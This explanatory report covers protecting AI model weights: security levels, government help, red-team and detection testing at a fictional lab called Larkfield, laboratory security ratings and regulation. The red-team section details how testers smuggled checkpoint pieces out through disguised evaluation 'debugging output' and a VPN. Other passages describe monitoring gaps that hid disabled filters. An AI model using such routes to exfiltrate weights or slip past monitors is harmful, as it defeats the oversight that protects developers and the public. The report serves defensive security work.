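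More evidence may come from the task force's side. MATS says Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres with leading laboratories. She now runs a company devoted to SL5, so a laboratory's own account of the results would be more persuasive than hers.

### Help from governments

Some of the draft's requirements are easier to meet with a government's cooperation. The National Security Agency certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the one the draft requires, but only for government bodies and their contractors. The Trusted Foundry programme, through which the US government obtains chips from vetted manufacturers, is restricted in the same way.

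Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work on model weights, proposes a national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The programme would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and support across all of them. It would give the government and industry the option of SL5 without committing them to use it, which is also the task force's approach.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include help with vetting staff, intelligence about threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, better security for data centres, and research that companies cannot undertake alone. The memorandum does not guarantee any of these forms of help.

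Companies may hesitate to rely on a government that can also restrict them. Just Security recounts that a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the rule on 30 June. A laboratory that depended on government vetting would have more to lose in such a dispute.

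### What experts would do first

*AI Security Priorities* ranks measures of this kind against other work on AI security. The researchers, mostly from RAND and the security company Irregular, first interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited, which gave them a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort involved, and two researchers counted existing work on each project.

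The team converted the five ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. One rating of 5 therefore counts as much as ten ratings of 4, and the ranking mostly reflects how many people gave a project the top mark. Cost-effectiveness followed from this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

For example, a hardware project that scores 40 for importance and 4 for effort, with one group already working on it, would get 40 ÷ (4 × 2) = 5. A project that scores 20 for importance and 2 for effort, with nobody working on it, would rank higher because it gets 20 ÷ (2 × 1) = 10.

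| Project | Rank for importance | Rank for cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states | 1 | Not in the top ten |
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2 | 6 |
| Confidential computing | 4 | Not in the top ten |
| Partnerships between government and industry | 6 | Not in the top ten |
| Secure weight module | 8 | Not in the top ten |
| Government background checks for sensitive staff | Not in the top ten | 10 |

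The experts considered protective hardware important, but it did not reach the top ten once the team took effort and existing work into account. This fits the task force's view that hardware needs a long lead time, but gives less support to the idea that every laboratory should start with it. Of these projects, only sharing information about threats ranked highly both on importance alone and after the adjustment for effort and existing work.

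The exact ranks deserve little weight because the panel had only fourteen people, and with this scale a single changed vote could move a project several places. Irregular, which helped design the method, sells security testing and audits and could profit from several of the recommendations, including the standards for attack testing that ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

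Larkfield rents its machines, so it cannot build shielded rooms. But a defence contractor has asked whether it could upload drawings to Larkfield, and a state might well want them. Larkfield decides to process the drawings on 64 GPUs in a separate region that its cloud provider isolates for government work. The provider charges about $2.2 million a year for these, double its usual price. This setup would not meet SL5, but the likely threat to the drawings is a standard OC4 operation. Larkfield quotes the contractor a price that covers the full cost and does not move its other customers. It also asks for accelerators with attestation in its next rental contract, because asking is free and the provider may need two years to supply them.

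## Testing the controls and reporting on them

The defence contractor will want evidence that Larkfield's safeguards work before it uploads any drawings, and written policies will not be enough. Larkfield therefore tests its controls in several ways, from automatic checks every few minutes to a staged theft attempt every year.

### Configuration checks

Larkfield's software already compares the cluster's settings with the approved files every five minutes. This kind of configuration check covers more for the money than any other test. It finds storage that has been opened to the public, or a container running with too many rights. It cannot find flaws in the approved settings themselves, and it misses any setting that the files leave out.

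Anthropic had a failure of the second kind from May 2025 to April 2026, when its filters for dangerous biology blocked nothing in traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts this traffic at about 133 million exchanges from about 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the problem did not show up in the logs. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. An alarm on a weight store could fail in the same way, although these filters do not protect weights.

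An organisation can test each control by triggering it on purpose. Every hour, a small job in each of Larkfield's node pools tries to reach a forbidden address, and the security team gets an alert if the attempt succeeds or if it is blocked but not logged.

### Penetration tests and red teams

In a penetration test, hired specialists search an agreed set of systems for weaknesses, often for a week or two, and list what they find. The test is good at finding unpatched software and careless permissions. It misses anything outside the agreed set, and it is a poor measure of how well defenders detect intrusions if they know the testers are there.

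A red team gets a goal instead of a list of systems to test, and few of the defenders know about the exercise. Larkfield's red team has to steal a decoy, because a copy of the real weights on a tester's computer would be a security breach. The decoy is an 800-gigabyte file of random numbers in the same format as a real checkpoint, and it sits in the weight store under the usual rules. The four testers have four weeks and start with the laptop and account of a researcher who has agreed to help, because stealing a password would take time and prove little. Copying the whole file at Larkfield's limit of 0.5 megabits per second would take months, so their goal is to get 5 gigabytes out, which takes about 22 hours at that rate.

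They succeed in the second week. A colleague refuses their request to open the decoy directly, so they propose a change to the evaluation code that saves extra "debugging output" with the test scores. The reviewer approves it without noticing that the output consists of pieces of the checkpoint. The evaluation job, which is allowed to read the file, writes the pieces to its results folder, and the testers download them to the laptop through the company's VPN. Larkfield had limited traffic to the internet but not to its own staff, so the download runs at 100 megabits per second and takes less than seven minutes. The full model would have taken under 18 hours. An alert appears, but the engineer on call dismisses it as a normal download.

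Each control had passed its configuration check, but the theft succeeded because of a gap between them. Larkfield now limits the size of each job's results and treats the VPN as a route by which data can leave.

A red team's failure to break in is much weaker evidence about security than a success. If three independent attempts fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 63%, because three failures in a row would then happen about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). It takes 29 failures in a row to bring that upper limit down to 10%. Running 29 such exercises would be too expensive, so Larkfield has software repeat the known attacks every week and pays people to look for new ones.

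Larkfield's exercise is meant to represent an OC3 attack, but it uses four people for four weeks, while RAND assumes ten professionals working for several months. Testers also follow rules that criminals ignore, such as not bribing or threatening anyone.

In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published non-binding plans to have outside red teams simulate dishonest insiders and compromised suppliers, and to test the security of its buildings. It also planned to leave fake weights in its systems as traps. Larkfield likewise leaves its decoy in its systems as a trap after the exercise. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the file, so almost any attempt to read it should trigger an alarm. However, an insider who knows which file is fake will avoid it.

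An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 testing Anthropic's internal monitoring by trying to defeat it. The August commentary reports several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

### Detection drills and recovery exercises

In a detection drill, the security team causes a suspicious event without warning and records when the alert appears, when a person looks at it and when someone cuts off access. These times are useful only when compared with the time a thief needs. Larkfield has about 15 days to notice the theft of compressed weights.

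Larkfield judges its drills by the slowest response rather than the average, because a thief can choose a time when the response is likely to be slow. In five of its last six drills, someone cut off access within an hour. The sixth was on a Sunday and took 19 hours, which brought the average to about four hours.

Real incidents are a harder test than drills, because a drill can only test events that someone thought of. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the first of Anthropic's 2026 evaluation incidents happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic says it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, so it responded quickly once the review began.

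One reason for the delay may be that the monitors examined little of the traffic. The August commentary places the cyber incidents in a category of internal traffic, and Anthropic's monitor checked 0.2% of that category. If the monitor picks each exchange at random, it has about a 2% chance of checking at least one of ten harmful exchanges (1 − 0.998¹⁰).

Recovery exercises test whether an organisation can restore its systems after its other controls have failed. Larkfield aims to resume training from a trusted checkpoint within one day of an attack. In its first exercise, engineers took 31 hours to rebuild the cluster in an empty cloud account, partly because the instructions were on an internal website that ran on the cluster they were replacing. They then printed the instructions, and the second attempt took 19 hours.

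Even a fast restart can bring back a tampered checkpoint, because if an intruder altered it a month ago, the backups contain the altered version too. The exercise therefore sets a fictional break-in date, and the engineers have to find a checkpoint from before that date and verify its signature.

### Larkfield's scorecard

| Control | Test | Target | Latest result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
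| Two approvals for copying weights | 12 invented requests in a year | Approvers refuse all 12 | They refused 11 | Failed |
| Block on outbound traffic | Hourly attempts to reach a forbidden address | No contact | No contact in 90 days | Passed |
| Limit on outbound data | Dummy data through every exit at once | 0.5 megabits per second in total | No limit on the VPN; on target after the repair | Passed on retest |
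| Protection of weights as a whole | Red team tries to take 5 gigabytes of the decoy | The team fails | It succeeded in the second week | Failed; new exercise in six months |
| Detection of theft | Six unannounced attempts to read the decoy | Access ends within four hours | 19 hours at worst | Failed |
| End of access for leavers | Try each leaver's credentials after an hour | None works | One of seven kept a working cloud key for three days | Failed |
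| Signed models | Offer a serving machine an altered model and an outdated one | It loads neither | It loaded neither | Passed |
| Recovery | Rebuild the cluster in an empty account | 24 hours | 31 hours, then 19 | Passed on retest |
| Insider-threat programme | No direct test | None | Records of training and reports | Unproven |

Larkfield does not combine these results into a percentage, because an attacker needs only one open route and a laboratory that scored 90% could still be easy to steal from. Each failure has a named owner and a date for the next test. The last row stays on the scorecard so that the board can see what has not been tested.

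The contractor gets a shorter version with the dates, the scope and the number of failures still open. Larkfield accurately tells the contractor that the laboratory is "working towards SL3" and removes a salesperson's claim from the brochure that it already meets SL3.

### What a certificate shows

Customers more often ask for a certificate. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 report, although strictly that is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. The company describes its system and controls, and an independent accounting firm compares them with criteria set by the accountants' professional body. The report always covers security, and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and accurate processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, and lists the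 exceptions the auditor found. ISO/IEC 27001 certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit every year.

A Type 2 report is evidence that people follow a procedure, but it can easily miss rare failures because auditors check only a sample. Larkfield's staff make about 520 requests for weights a year. If approvers wrongly granted five of them, an auditor who examines 25 at random has a 78% chance of seeing none of the five. Auditors also do not normally try to break in, and the report may leave out the cloud provider, which has its own report.

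Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO certificate corresponds to a RAND security level, and each covers only the systems in its scope. A reader of a SOC 2 report should look at the scope and the exceptions before the auditor's opinion.

### How the leading laboratories rate

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah as *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, said it could not verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company.

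Both companies replied to the *Financial Times*, according to newmoney's Greek summary of its report. Anthropic said it had made particularly great efforts to protect its models and had invested more in recent months. It called defence against states a matter of national security that needs continuing cooperation between industry and governments. OpenAI said that protecting its weights was among its highest priorities and that its layers of defence used its own most advanced models. In newmoney's summary, neither company disputed the rating or offered a different one. newmoney also stresses that the rating estimates how well the companies could resist an attack, and does not mean that anyone has stolen a model.

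The sources who spoke openly were critical. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who is now research director at IAPS, put both companies below full SL3. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, who thinks the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

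A rating without a named assessor, a method or a list of the systems examined is weak evidence, but Anthropic's own statements make this one more credible. According to the commentary's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company designs its protection of weights to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic adds that no leading developer can yet stop those attackers. Because it excludes sophisticated insiders, Anthropic does not claim to meet all of SL3, so a rating of "just below" SL3 is roughly consistent with its report.

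Before 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. That day, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It activated ASL-3 later that month. Anthropic logged the footnote change as a minor revision, but it removed from the standard's scope the attackers that are hardest to stop.

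Anthropic expects the problem to grow for three reasons. It is adding machines at providers whose security is uneven, and its models are improving faster than its defences. Its measures to stop people copying a model through the model's answers also make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

OpenAI has tightened its security too. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, also based on reporting by the *Financial Times*, describes the measures in place in 2025. OpenAI had introduced biometric access controls, kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and let staff discuss a secret project only with colleagues cleared for it. Outsiders cannot determine a security level from this list because they don't know how many exceptions there are or whether a red team has beaten the controls.

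SaferAI, a non-profit, made a broader comparison by grading the safety frameworks of 12 developers. These are the policies in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

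| Part of the framework | What the criteria ask for | Median score | Score if one company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | A list of known risks, a search for unknown ones, and models of how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | A stated limit on acceptable risk, and thresholds that trigger specific safeguards | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Security against theft, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
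| Governing risks | Clear decision-makers, independent challenge, audits and openness | 20% | 75% |

Protection against theft is only one part of one row, so these are not security scores. They are also based on what companies promise rather than what they do, so a company with excellent defences and a vague policy would score badly. Anthropic's score is out of date because the company rewrote its whole policy in February 2026.

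The results on governance are the most relevant to testing. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. The framework at such a company does not establish who has to tell the board if a red team finds an embarrassing vulnerability.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on the company's model weights. In the public version, Anthropic withholds its caveats about six of them and does not say which six, so readers cannot tell how serious the caveats are.

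In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) explained that it removes text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. The first reason is sound for some kinds of detail. If Larkfield published its limit on outbound data and the level that triggers an alert, a thief could stay just under both.

Cryptographers design encryption and signature systems to stay secure even when an attacker knows everything except the key. Detection, however, depends partly on the attacker not knowing what triggers an alert. A laboratory can therefore justify hiding alert thresholds and unrepaired faults. It has much less reason to hide the date of its last red-team exercise, the class of attacker simulated, the name of the testing company, or whether the testers reached their goal. Publishing these details after the repairs would help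 customers and regulators far more than attackers.

A trusted reviewer can examine the text a company hides. For the 2025 pilot, METR and an internal Anthropic team read all the hidden text and commented on whether the company was right to hide it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not use this power for the August report. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called in December for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

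### What laws and agreements require

The rules so far mostly require companies to describe their security. None of them prescribes a RAND level.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they must secure or disclose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Companies that sign and have models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | A security goal that includes insiders and outside non-state attackers; protection of unreleased weights; a framework and model reports for regulators | The EU's AI Office |
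| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | A public framework, including how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | The state's attorney general, without compulsory audits |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, on similar terms | A public framework, and reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general |
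| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large developers | Audits in addition to disclosure | Auditors |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor; the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it |

The EU code comes closest to requiring tests. Signatories are supposed to check their own security through measures such as red teaming and, where they lack the expertise, outside reviews. Signing is optional, but the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines they run on, so a company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance another way. The code requires signatories to consider insiders but does not specify how capable an insider they must be able to stop.

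California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, though SaferAI's researchers point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to cut off a thief within four hours is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate" security. The law lets companies redact details to protect their cybersecurity, as long as they keep the full text for five years.

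The rules also differ on when a company must report stolen weights. The EU code requires it to report the theft to the AI Office within days. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a government could copy a model without the company having to report it.

Illinois's audits could add the most if auditors can order red-team exercises and read the results, which would give outsiders their first regular evidence about whether the controls work. An audit that only compares the framework with other documents would have the same weakness as a certificate.

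Larkfield is too small for any of these rules to apply. Its 90-day run on 2,000 GPUs, at about 400 trillion operations per second each, used roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A 145-day run on the same machines would pass the European threshold, so Larkfield now estimates each new run's total before approving it.
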